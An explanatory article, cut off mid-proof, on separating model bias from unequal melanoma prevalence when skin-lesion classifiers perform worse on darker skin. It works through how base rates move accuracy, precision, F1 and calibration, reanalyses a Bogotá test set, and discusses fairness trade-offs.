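# Telling model bias from uneven disease prevalence when a skin-lesion classifier does worse on darker skin

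## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer model that uses a photograph of a mole, patch or other mark on the skin to score how likely it is to be malignant (cancerous). Developers train these models on large collections of images with known diagnoses. A clinic might use one to choose which lesions to biopsy, which means removing all or part of the lesion so that a pathologist can examine the tissue. A phone app might use one to advise people whether to see a doctor.

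Skin-lesion classifiers often do worse on darker skin. Melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, is also far rarer in people with darker skin. US registries record it in white people at more than thirty times the rate in Black people. The lower accuracy could arise because the classifier is worse at assessing dark skin or because the disease is less prevalent there. Comparing these explanations requires first defining "accuracy", because rarity affects the usual performance measures in quite different ways.

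### From photograph to flag

The classifier gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys it sets a threshold, and the classifier flags lesions that score above the threshold as suspicious and clears the rest. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more people who have none. Two hospitals can therefore get different error rates from the same software if they set different thresholds.

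Suppose that a classifier examines 1,000 lesions, with these made-up results:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of lesions in a given group and setting that are malignant. If 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, the prevalence is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, so if it flags 80 of those 100, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears, so if it clears 810 of the other 900, its specificity is 90%. Neither measure depends directly on prevalence, because sensitivity is calculated only from malignant lesions and specificity only from benign ones.

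Accuracy depends on the base rate. It is the share of all lesions that the classifier judges correctly, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%. It equals the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 90%), so in this table specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity. Positive predictive value, also called precision, depends on the base rate too, because it combines counts from the malignant and benign columns. It is the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged lesions are benign.

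ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,000 lesions make 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them, the classifier flagged the malignant lesion and cleared the benign one, so the malignant lesion certainly scored higher. In 20 × 90 = 1,800 it did the reverse, so the malignant lesion certainly scored lower. In the remaining 23,400 pairs, both lesions fall on the same side of the threshold, and we would need the raw scores to know which scored higher. The classifier's ROC-AUC could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the scores as well as the flags.

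A model is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that 10% of the lesions it gives a 10% risk are malignant, and likewise at other levels of risk. A model can be calibrated overall but not within one group. Suppose it gives 200 lesions a risk of 10%, and 20 are malignant. If 160 of the lesions are on light skin, with 19 cancers, and 40 are on dark skin, with one, the observed risks are about 12% and 2.5%. The predicted risk for the lesions on dark skin is then four times the observed risk, which can't be seen from the pooled figure.

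### Melanoma in white and Black Americans

Papers on skin-lesion classifiers tend to repeat the same epidemiology. They give melanoma incidence as 23.5 new cases a year per 100,000 white people and 1.0 per 100,000 Black people. They also report that the cancer had already spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes, or further, by diagnosis (regional or distant disease) in 12.6% of white patients and 34.1% of Black patients. The incidence figures are more out of date than the figures on spread.

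Incidence means new cases per year in a population. *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* (Okobi, Abreo and colleagues, 2024) gives 2021 rates from the national registry database of 30.2 per 100,000 white people and 0.9 per 100,000 Black people. The ratio has thus risen from about 24 to about 34. Between 1999 and 2021, the white rate rose by about 65% while the Black rate stayed close to 1. Okobi and colleagues attribute the general rise in melanoma to more exposure to ultraviolet light, better diagnosis and greater awareness, and the last two reflect medical care as much as skin.

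Papers such as *MST-AI* (Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still cite the older stage figures. A systematic review, *Disparities in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnosis and Survival*, attributes the 12.6% to a 2021 analysis by Qian and colleagues of registry data going back to 1975. *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans* (Culp and Lunsford, 2019) used cases from 2011 to 2015 across the whole US population and found 14% for white patients and 34% for Black patients, so the newer figures differ little from the older ones. More recent data are consistent with these figures. In a study of registry data from 2000 to 2021, distant disease alone made up 18% of Black patients' melanomas, according to Healio's *Melanoma more common among women with skin of color* (2024).

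The American Cancer Society (2025) reports five-year relative survival rates of 70% for Black patients and 94% for white patients, among the widest gaps for any cancer. Relative survival rates exclude deaths from other causes. *Cancer statistics for African American and Black people, 2025*, the society's periodic review (Saka, Giaquinto and colleagues, 2025), gives cases and deaths by sex.

| | White | Black | Years | Source |
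|---|---|---|---|---|
| New melanomas per 100,000 men | 38.1 | 1.1 | 2017–2021 | Saka and colleagues |
| New melanomas per 100,000 women | 25.9 | 0.9 | 2017–2021 | Saka and colleagues |
| Melanoma deaths per 100,000 men | 3.8 | 0.4 | 2018–2022 | Saka and colleagues |
| Melanoma deaths per 100,000 women | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2018–2022 | Saka and colleagues |
| Localized at diagnosis | 78% | 55% | 2011–2015 | Culp and Lunsford |
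| Regional at diagnosis | 9% | 18% | 2011–2015 | Culp and Lunsford |
| Distant at diagnosis | 5% | 16% | 2011–2015 | Culp and Lunsford |
| Five-year relative survival | 94% | 70% | 2014–2020 | American Cancer Society |

Melanoma is very rare in Black patients, but those who have it are more likely to die of it than white patients with the disease. Black men get melanoma at about 3% of the rate of white men but die of it at 9% of the rate; for women, the figures are 4% and 16%. Late diagnosis is part of the reason but probably not all of it, because Culp and Lunsford found lower survival among Black patients even when the cancer was still localized (85.8% against 97.5%).

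### Race, skin tone and the lesions in front of the camera

None of these figures measures skin tone. Registries take race from medical reports, and Culp and Lunsford note that skin tone varies widely among people of the same race. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts and Figures* (2026) describes race and ethnicity as social constructs that group together quite different populations.

Image collections, by contrast, often lack race labels. The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), among the largest with more than 80,000 images, has no labels for race or skin color, as Khalkhali and colleagues point out. Researchers who do label skin tone usually use the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) that the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in 1975 to describe how skin burns and tans. An auditor who explains a gap between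 types I–II and types V–VI by citing incidence in white and Black Americans is therefore combining two datasets that share no variable. The auditor can reasonably infer the direction of the prevalence effect but can only guess its size.

Incidence also has the wrong denominator. It counts cancers per 100,000 people, most of whom will not have a lesion photographed that year, but a classifier is given only photographed lesions. If 100,000 white people have 30 melanomas a year and their doctors photograph 3,000 lesions, including the melanomas, the base rate among the photographed lesions is 1%. If 100,000 Black people have one melanoma and their doctors photograph 100 lesions, the base rate is also 1%, despite a thirtyfold difference in incidence. If the doctors had photographed 1,000 lesions in the second population, it would be 0.1%. Only the clinic's own records can show whether 1% or 0.1%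 is closer to the truth. Researchers can also fix the base rate by design, as they did for Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images by matching lesions across skin tones.

Cancer statisticians also use "prevalence" to mean the number of people living with a disease. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the National Cancer Institute's registry program, puts this at about 1.57 million people for melanoma in 2023. This number describes the population and doesn't give the base rate of melanoma in any set of photographs.

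A classifier may also have to label skin cancers other than melanoma as malignant. The American Cancer Society estimates that basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which are common and mostly curable, account for more than 5 million US diagnoses a year, compared with an expected 112,000 invasive melanomas in 2026. Doctors do not have to report these carcinomas to cancer registries, so there are no registry rates by race to compare with the melanoma rates. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the thirtyfold ratio for melanoma applies to a test set that includes all skin cancers.

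Where melanoma grows on the body also differs between groups. Acral lentiginous melanoma arises on the palms, the soles or under the nails. Among melanomas of a specified type, Culp and Lunsford found that it made up 46% in Black patients and 2% in white patients. Nearly two-thirds of the Black patients' tumors had no specified type, and acral melanomas made up 16.7% of all their melanomas. The share is higher in Black patients because other types are much rarer in them, not because acral melanoma is more common. *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* (2023) gives US rates of 1.8 cases a year per million Black people and 2.3 per million white people for 2010–2019.

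The share still matters for a classifier because it affects the case mix, which is the blend of diagnoses, body sites and disease stages among the lesions tested. An acral melanoma often looks like a bruise on a hand, a foot or a nail. A model trained on moles from backs and forearms may have seen very few examples of it.

### Blaming the model, blaming the disease

One explanation is that the model is biased because its training images include too few lesions on dark skin. *Distinct presentation of melanoma in Black patients* (2024) used registry records of 492,597 Americans whose melanoma had not spread to distant organs, and only 1,499 of them (0.3%) were Black. A model trained on melanoma images in that proportion could easily come to rely on the contrast between a dark, irregular shape and the pale skin around it, which is weaker on dark skin. If this explanation is right, the model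 will still miss more cancers or raise more false alarms on dark skin when it is tested on equal numbers of the same kinds of cancer and benign lesion on light and dark skin, even though the photographs contain information that a better-trained model would use.

The rival explanation is that the classifier does worse because the disease itself differs between the groups. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, protects the skin's deeper layers from ultraviolet light, so at least part of the difference in melanoma risk has a known biological cause that better software cannot remove. The American Cancer Society puts the lifetime risk at about 3% for white people and 0.1% for Black people. When cancer is rarer, a lesion that the classifier flags is less likely to be cancer, even if sensitivity and specificity are exactly the same in both groups. The cancers may also be harder to recognize on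 dark skin. Acral melanomas tend not to follow the rules doctors teach for spotting melanoma by eye (asymmetry, border, color, diameter). If they form a larger share of the melanomas on dark skin, dermatologists might well do worse there too, and so might the best possible classifier based on photographs.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging, makes the general point behind this second explanation. When a disease looks different in different groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them, so a performance gap alone is a poor measure of the model's bias.

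The question is testable because the two explanations predict different results once the base rates and the diagnoses are equal. They are not fully separate, though, because the rarity of the disease is one cause of the shortage of images, and that shortage can cause the weak model. A developer who answers a complaint by saying that melanoma is rare on dark skin may therefore have explained how the defect came about without showing that there is no defect.

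Jones and colleagues name three ways the data can differ between groups. A prevalence disparity, which some papers call label shift, is a difference in how often the disease occurs in the data. A presentation disparity, or presentation shift, is a difference in how the same disease looks in the image. An annotation disparity is a difference in how lesions are diagnosed or labelled, for example if doctors sent suspicious moles on light skin for biopsy but judged those on dark skin by eye.

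"Parallel bias" is a useful, though nonstandard, term for a model performing worse on a group in which the disease is also less common, as when a classifier does worse on darker skin and fewer of the lesions there are cancers. Model bias or the difference in disease frequency could explain the worse performance, and more of the same data may not show which does. Jones and colleagues use skin-lesion biopsies as one of their examples. If patients of some racial groups have trouble getting to a dermatology clinic, the share of cancers among their images will not reflect the true rate of disease. A low count of melanomas on dark skin could mean that the population seldom gets melanoma or that its patients seldom reach the clinic, and the images and labels could look the same in both cases.

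## What unequal prevalence does to accuracy and other measures

Suppose a classifier catches the same share of cancers and clears the same share of benign lesions on darker and lighter skin, and only the prevalence of cancer differs. Any gap in a performance measure must then come from prevalence. The case is artificial, but an auditor can use it to work out how large a gap lower prevalence could produce without any fault in the model.

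Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of malignant and benign lesions. With p for the base rate, that is:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Writing this out for each group and subtracting one from the other leaves:

accuracy gap = (p on lighter skin − p on darker skin) × (sensitivity − specificity)

The table below applies this to illustrative base rates of 10% on lighter skin and 1% on darker skin. The ordinary setting uses a moderate threshold. The triage setting uses a low one so that the classifier misses few cancers, and the cautious setting uses a high one so that it flags only the most suspicious lesions.

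| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 1% | PPV at 10% | PPV at 1% | F1 at 10% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 33% | 4.3% | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Triage | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.307 | 13% | 1.4% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 61% | 12% | 0.65 | 0.21 |

(PPV is positive predictive value; F1 comes up below.)

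A tenfold difference in prevalence lowers accuracy on darker skin by less than one point in the ordinary setting and by about six points in the triage setting. In the cautious setting, accuracy is about two points higher on darker skin, because most lesions there are benign and the classifier is better at classifying benign lesions than malignant ones. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a rule that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of cases are positive. The same rule would be only 90% accurate at a prevalence of 10%, so it would look better on darker skin, where disease is rarer.

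Lower prevalence alone can therefore reduce accuracy on darker skin only if the classifier's sensitivity is higher than its specificity. If specificity is higher, a developer who blames rarity for the lower accuracy is wrong, because rarity raises accuracy on darker skin and makes the model's deficit look smaller than it is.

The formula also limits how large the effect can be. With base rates of 10% and 1%, the accuracy gap can't exceed nine points, and it reaches nine only if the classifier flags every lesion. Most classifiers stay well below that limit. Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, pooled seven test sets and got a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85. With those values and the same base rates, the accuracy gap would be about 0.3 points. Seven test sets covering various conditions are a rough guide to any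 particular skin-cancer model, but if the model's sensitivity and specificity are anywhere near that close to each other, prevalence can't explain a ten-point gap.

### Precision, F1 and precision-recall curves

Positive predictive value (precision) is much more sensitive to the base rate. Take 1,000 lesions in the ordinary setting. At a base rate of 10%, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 cancers and 180 of the 900 benign lesions, so a third of the flagged lesions are malignant. At 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 cancers and 198 of the 990 benign lesions. Precision falls to 9 in 207, or 4.3%, although the classifier has not changed. The general formula is:

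PPV = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The odds that a flagged lesion is malignant equal the odds before classification multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here that multiplier is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 22. The multiplier depends on the classifier and its threshold, while the starting odds depend on the proportion of lesions in the group that are malignant.

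A drop in precision that comes entirely from prevalence still matters to patients. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) says predictive values are of direct interest to practitioners because they give the chance of disease once the result is known. If doctors biopsy every flagged lesion, patients in the 1% group will have 22 needless biopsies for each cancer found, compared with two in the 10% group. But the drop is not evidence that the classifier recognizes cancer less well on darker skin.

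Negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are benign, rises as the base rate falls, from 98.6% to 99.9% in the ordinary setting. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that the rarer the disease, the more a doctor can trust a negative result and the less a positive one. An audit that reported only negative predictive value could therefore make the classifier look safer on darker skin.

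Machine-learning papers often report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number. It is twice the number of correctly flagged cancers, divided by that same figure plus the false alarms and the missed cancers. In terms of the base rate:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity / [1 + sensitivity + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) / p]

The base rate p enters the F1 formula only through (1 − p) / p, the number of benign lesions per malignant one. When the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, that ratio rises from 9 to 99 and makes the denominator larger. In the ordinary setting, F1 drops from 0.49 to 0.08, which could easily be mistaken for a fault in the model.

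The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the predicted and true labels, also changes with prevalence, even though it uses all four cells of the results table. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), the coefficient falls from 0.70 on the development data to 0.56 on data where cancers are rarer, while sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90.

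A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (which machine-learning researchers call recall) as the threshold moves. Average precision summarizes the area under the curve. It doesn't rely on a fixed threshold, but it still depends on prevalence because every point on the curve includes a precision. Baygin and colleagues showed this by starting with 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeating each negative score 99 times. This cut the prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing the scores themselves, and average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Random guessing has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so an average precision of 0.35 is poor when half the lesions are malignant and quite good when 1% are.

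Unequal prevalence can do harm before any audit, while developers are still tuning and choosing models. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that when prevalence differs enough between groups, tuning a model to raise the area under the precision-recall curve favors the group with more disease. The paper advises against using the measure where fairness between groups matters. A developer who uses it to pick the best of twenty candidate models might choose one that ranks lesions well on lighter skin and badly on darker skin. The lower prevalence on darker skin would then have helped cause a real defect in the model.

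### Why sensitivity, specificity and ROC-AUC stay put

Sensitivity is calculated only from malignant lesions and specificity only from benign ones, so adding a thousand benign moles of the same kind to a test set changes neither. ROC-AUC also stays the same, because the extra moles add correctly and wrongly ranked pairs in the same proportion as before. When Baygin and colleagues repeated their negative scores, ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866.

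The words "of the same kind" require that malignant lesions get the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that benign lesions do too. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when this holds. It holds if the groups differ only in how common the disease is, so that lesions of each class look alike in both, and the model doesn't use group membership. Sensitivity and specificity at any given threshold are then equal across groups, whether the model is good or bad. Comparing cancers with cancers and benign lesions with benign lesions therefore removes the whole performance gap.

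The guarantee fails if the disease looks different in the two groups or if the model uses group membership. A photograph of a lesion usually shows the surrounding skin, so a classifier could infer skin tone without being given a label and lower its scores for skin tones in which cancer was rare in the training data.

The condition isn't safe to assume in ordinary medical practice either. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, some of which showed specificity falling by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. These shifts probably come from differences in the patients rather than from prevalence itself. Places with a lot of disease tend to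 see more advanced cases, which are easier to recognize, and more healthy people with suspicious signs, who are harder to clear. A difference in sensitivity between skin tones can reflect a similar difference in the cases, so an auditor has to match the cases before blaming the model.

A model does not stay calibrated when prevalence changes, even if it scores lesions the same way in both groups. Suppose its predicted risks are correct for lighter skin, where the base rate is 10%, and the base rate for darker skin is 1%. The odds of disease before scoring are then 11 times lower for darker skin (1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9), and so are the true odds at every score. A lesion on darker skin with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of about 8%. The model still ranks lesions as well as it does on lighter skin, but its predicted risks are too high.

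### A precision gap on darker skin in Bogotá

In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images from Austria and Australia. They tested the networks on the BOSQUE test set, 165 images from Bogotá with 107 lesions on lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I–III) and 58 on darker skin (types IV–VI). All the images were dermoscopic, meaning doctors took them through a magnifying instrument held to the skin.

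Precision was far lower on darker skin for every network. ResNet50's precision was 0.897 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin, while its sensitivity differed much less, at 0.886 and 0.789. The researchers took the results as evidence of racial bias in HAM10000. They also wrote that lower precision meant the models were more likely to call cancers benign on darker skin. That is a misreading, because sensitivity, not precision, measures how often a model misses cancers.

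How much of the precision gap could prevalence explain? The malignant share in each group follows from the published figures, because the accuracy formula also works backwards:

p = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

On lighter skin, ResNet50's accuracy was 0.841 and its specificity 0.714, which gives a malignant share of p = 0.127 / 0.172, or 74% (79 of 107 lesions). On darker skin, its accuracy was 0.655 and its specificity 0.590, which gives 33% (19 of 58 lesions). These counts reproduce the published precision of all five networks to three decimal places, so they are almost certainly right.

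The base rates differed by 41 percentage points. A rule that flagged every lesion without looking at the image would have had a precision of 74% on lighter skin and 33% on darker skin, which is the same 41-point gap that ResNet50 had.

A fairer calculation keeps the classifier's actual behavior and changes only the base rate. If ResNet50 had kept its lighter-skin sensitivity and specificity on the darker-skin lesions, its precision there would have been 0.602. The fall from 0.897 to 0.602 is 72% of the gap. Starting from its darker-skin sensitivity and specificity instead puts the share at 87%; the two answers differ because the error rates differ between the groups as well. Here is the same calculation for all five networks, with the value for lighter skin first in each pair:

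| Network | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Share of precision gap from prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.886, 0.789 | 0.714, 0.590 | 0.897, 0.484 | 72–87% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.949, 0.895 | 0.393, 0.385 | 0.815, 0.415 | 96–97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.899, 0.947 | 0.500, 0.308 | 0.835, 0.400 | 85–91% |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 0.848, 0.737 | 0.393, 0.308 | 0.798, 0.341 | 86–90% |
| VGG16 | 0.975, 0.947 | 0.107, 0.000 | 0.755, 0.316 | 93–94% |

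Unequal prevalence therefore explains most of the headline result, but its share of the accuracy gap differs between the models. It accounts for 7 or 8 of the 19 percentage points between ResNet50's accuracy on lighter and darker skin, and for 21 to 23 of DenseNet121's 25 points. The share is larger for DenseNet121 because its sensitivity is much higher than its specificity.

The study's own summary measure, Predictive Representativity, has the same weakness. Morales-Forero and colleagues computed it as a group's score on some measure minus the score for the whole test set. For precision on darker skin, this difference was −0.30 for ResNet50 and would have been −0.27 for the rule that flags everything.

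Prevalence does not explain the whole gap, and the networks may well be worse on darker skin. Specificity was lower on darker skin for all five networks, and sensitivity was lower for four. The lower specificity is more interesting because, in Murad and colleagues' data, specificity tended to be higher where disease was rarer. ResNet50's ROC-AUC was also lower on darker skin (0.776 against 0.877), though DenseNet121's was only slightly lower (0.810 against 0.823).

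But the samples are very small. ResNet50 caught 15 of the 19 malignant lesions on darker skin, and a 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from about 57% to 91%. Morales-Forero and colleagues report p = 0.095 for the difference in sensitivity, which is already above the usual 0.05 threshold. Their test statistic matches a calculation that uses all the lesions as the sample sizes, 107 on lighter skin and 58 on darker skin. Sensitivity depends only on the malignant lesions, and the same test with those sample sizes, 79 and 19, gives p of about 0.27. The agreement among the five networks adds less evidence than five independent results would, because all five were trained on the same images and tested on the same 58 lesions.

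The base rates of 74% and 33% describe this test set, not Colombians in general. According to *BOSQUE Test set* (Jaramillo Arboleda, Sanchez Zapata and colleagues, 2025), the images came from dermatology consultations and outreach campaigns. People with a worrying lesion are presumably more likely to attend either. Morales-Forero and colleagues also counted actinic keratosis as malignant. Sunlight causes these precancerous patches mostly on pale skin, so including them probably widened the difference in base rates.

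### Which measures prevalence alone can move

The table assumes that both groups have the same threshold and, within each class, the same distribution of scores. "Rarer" means that the disease is less prevalent on darker skin.

| Measure | Can prevalence alone move it? | Direction when cancer is rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, by at most the difference in base rates | Down if sensitivity exceeds specificity, up if specificity exceeds sensitivity |
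| Positive predictive value (precision) | Yes, strongly | Down |
| Negative predictive value | Yes | Up |
| F1 | Yes, strongly | Down |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Yes | Down once cancers are already uncommon |
| Average precision (area under the precision-recall curve) | Yes, strongly | Down |
| Calibration | Yes | Predicted risks become too high if they were right at the higher base rate |
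| Sensitivity | No | – |
| Specificity | No | – |
| Balanced accuracy (the plain average of sensitivity and specificity) | No | – |
| ROC-AUC | No | – |

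## When the classifier uses skin tone as a clue to risk

Unequal prevalence can still change sensitivity and specificity if the classifier uses the skin around a lesion as a clue to risk. A model that has learned to give lower scores to all lesions on darker skin will miss more cancers there, even if it separates cancers from benign lesions equally well in both groups.

### Can a model tell skin type from the image?

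Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict a patient's group from a medical image alone. On Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of about 16,600 clinical photographs from online dermatology atlases, their models separated skin types I–III from types IV–VI with a ROC-AUC of 0.891. The ROC-AUC was 0.72 for sex and 0.80 for age on HAM10000, and about 0.94 and 0.95 for race on two collections of chest X-rays. The skin-type figure is rough because Fitzpatrick 17k contains many near-duplicate images, which could raise it, and inconsistent skin-type labels, which could lower it.

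A model can detect skin type without using it to judge disease. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease, froze the layers that extract features from the image, and retrained only the last step to predict age, race or sex. The features contained a good deal of demographic information. In chest X-ray models, stronger encoding of these traits was associated with larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. That is suggestive, but Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode a trait without using it, and they did not test skin tone.

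In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a dermatology model on images that dermatologists had labelled for clinical signs such as redness, without giving it the skin type. Within the same disease, the odds that a label recorded redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. The model reproduced the pattern on images it had not seen, with an odds ratio of 0.25. It must have picked up something in the images tied to skin tone, either skin color itself or the redness, which is fainter on dark skin.

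### Equal skill and half the sensitivity

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect in an idealized case. Suppose the disease looks the same on lighter and darker skin, and a single number x describes a lesion's appearance apart from the skin around it. In both groups, x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for benign lesions and 2 for malignant ones. The ROC-AUC is therefore 0.92 in both groups.

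The base rate is 10% on lighter skin and 1% on darker skin, and the clinic flags any lesion with at least a 10% risk of cancer. Bayes' rule says that:

odds of cancer after seeing the lesion = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a given x occurs among malignant lesions as among benign ones. For these two distributions it equals e^(2x − 2), which is 1 at the midpoint, x = 1, and increases with x.

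A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. On lighter skin, the odds of malignancy are 1 to 9 before the lesion is examined, so a likelihood ratio of 1 is enough and the cut-off is x = 1. That is one standard deviation below the malignant mean and one above the benign mean, so sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. On darker skin, the odds start at 1 to 99, so reaching 1 to 9 takes a likelihood ratio of 11 and the cut-off is x = 1 + ln(11)/2, or about 2.2. This is above the malignant mean, so the classifier misses more than half of malignant lesions. Sensitivity is 42% and specificity is 98.6%.

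A model that could not detect skin tone would instead start everyone at the base rate for all lesions, which is 9.1% if nine in ten lesions are on lighter skin.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1% |
| ROC-AUC, either model | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Model that uses skin tone:** sensitivity | 84% | 42% |
| Specificity | 84% | 98.6% |
| True risk of a lesion scored at 10% | 10% | 10% |
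| **Model that does not:** sensitivity | 83% | 83% |
| Specificity | 85% | 85% |
| True risk of a lesion scored at 10% | 11% | 1.1% |

The first model is calibrated in both groups and separates cancers from benign lesions equally well in each, yet it misses 58% of the cancers on darker skin and 16% of those on lighter skin. Balanced accuracy, which does not change with prevalence if the scores stay the same, falls from 84% on lighter skin to 70% on darker skin, while plain accuracy rises from 84% to 98%.

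By the clinic's own rule, the model is not wrong to do this. Of 10,000 lesions on darker skin, 100 are cancers. The model flags 42 of them, along with 138 benign lesions. Moving the cut-off back to x = 1 would catch another 42 cancers but flag another 1,433 benign lesions. Under 3% of the extra lesions flagged would be malignant, well short of the 10% that the clinic asks for. Someone with a melanoma on dark skin might reasonably object to the rule, and whether to set separate thresholds is a question about fairness that we can't settle with these calculations.

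Real models will fall between the two in the table, because an image rarely shows the skin type with certainty. If a model assigns an 80% probability to darker skin, its starting risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, and its sensitivity for lesions in such images is about 63%.

The defense of the first model also depends on its base rates matching those of the clinic that uses it. Suppose it moves to a clinic where dark-skinned patients come only with worrying lesions, and 10% of those lesions are malignant too. The model still uses a base rate of 1%. Its sensitivity stays at 42%, and a lesion that it scores at 10% now has a true risk of 55%. Skin tone was an accurate clue at the original site, but here it makes the model dangerously underestimate risk. The effects of such a move are hard to predict from results at the original site. When Yang and colleagues tested their X-ray models at outside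 hospitals, in five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient trait they examined, the models with smaller error gaps at the original site tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

### What even an optimal model cannot equalize

Pfohl and colleagues generalize the example. They consider an optimal model, whose score is exactly the probability of disease given the information it has, and ask whether it satisfies two kinds of equality between groups. Sufficiency means that lesions with the same score are equally likely to be malignant in both groups. Separation means that lesions with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so sensitivity and specificity match at every threshold.

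| What differs between the groups | Does the model know the group? | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only (label shift) | No | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Prevalence only (label shift) | Yes | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How the disease looks (presentation shift), with or without prevalence | No | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How the disease looks (presentation shift), with or without prevalence | Yes | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

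The first two rows are the two models in the worked example. The last two matter because melanoma on dark skin is more often on the palms, soles or nails than melanoma on light skin. If the disease looks different on dark and light skin, an optimal model can have unequal error rates even when the base rates are equal.

Leaving skin type out of the inputs does not put a model in the "No" rows. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the image identifies the group almost with certainty, a model without the group label behaves like a model that has it. Its risk estimate is an average of the estimates for each group, weighted by the probability of each group given the image. When one of those probabilities is close to 1, the average is close to that group's estimate. Images identify skin type less reliably than that, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, so a skin-lesion classifier may behave only partly like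 a model that is given skin type.

Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, then trained models on the altered data. When the group was hard to detect from the image (ROC-AUC below 0.9), as skin type was on Fitzpatrick 17k, accuracy measured against the correct labels did not drop significantly. When the group was easy to detect, it tended to lose more accuracy. This could mean that skin-type information is too weak to do much harm, although mislabelling a quarter of the cases lowers a group's apparent base rate by only a quarter. A tenfold difference in base rates makes the clue far more useful for prediction.

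Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use skin tone as a clue to risk. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, models given group membership as an input generally predicted better, both overall and within groups, when it added information that the other inputs lacked. However, sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell.

A better model cannot avoid this trade-off. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for positive cases in both groups, and the same for negative cases. The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in which critics pointed to its unequal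 error rates and defenders pointed to its calibration.

The proof is short. Let a be the average score of benign lesions, b the average score of malignant ones, and p the base rate. If a group's scores are calibrated, its average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p) × a + p × b = p

which rearranges to

a / (1 − b) = p / (1 − p)

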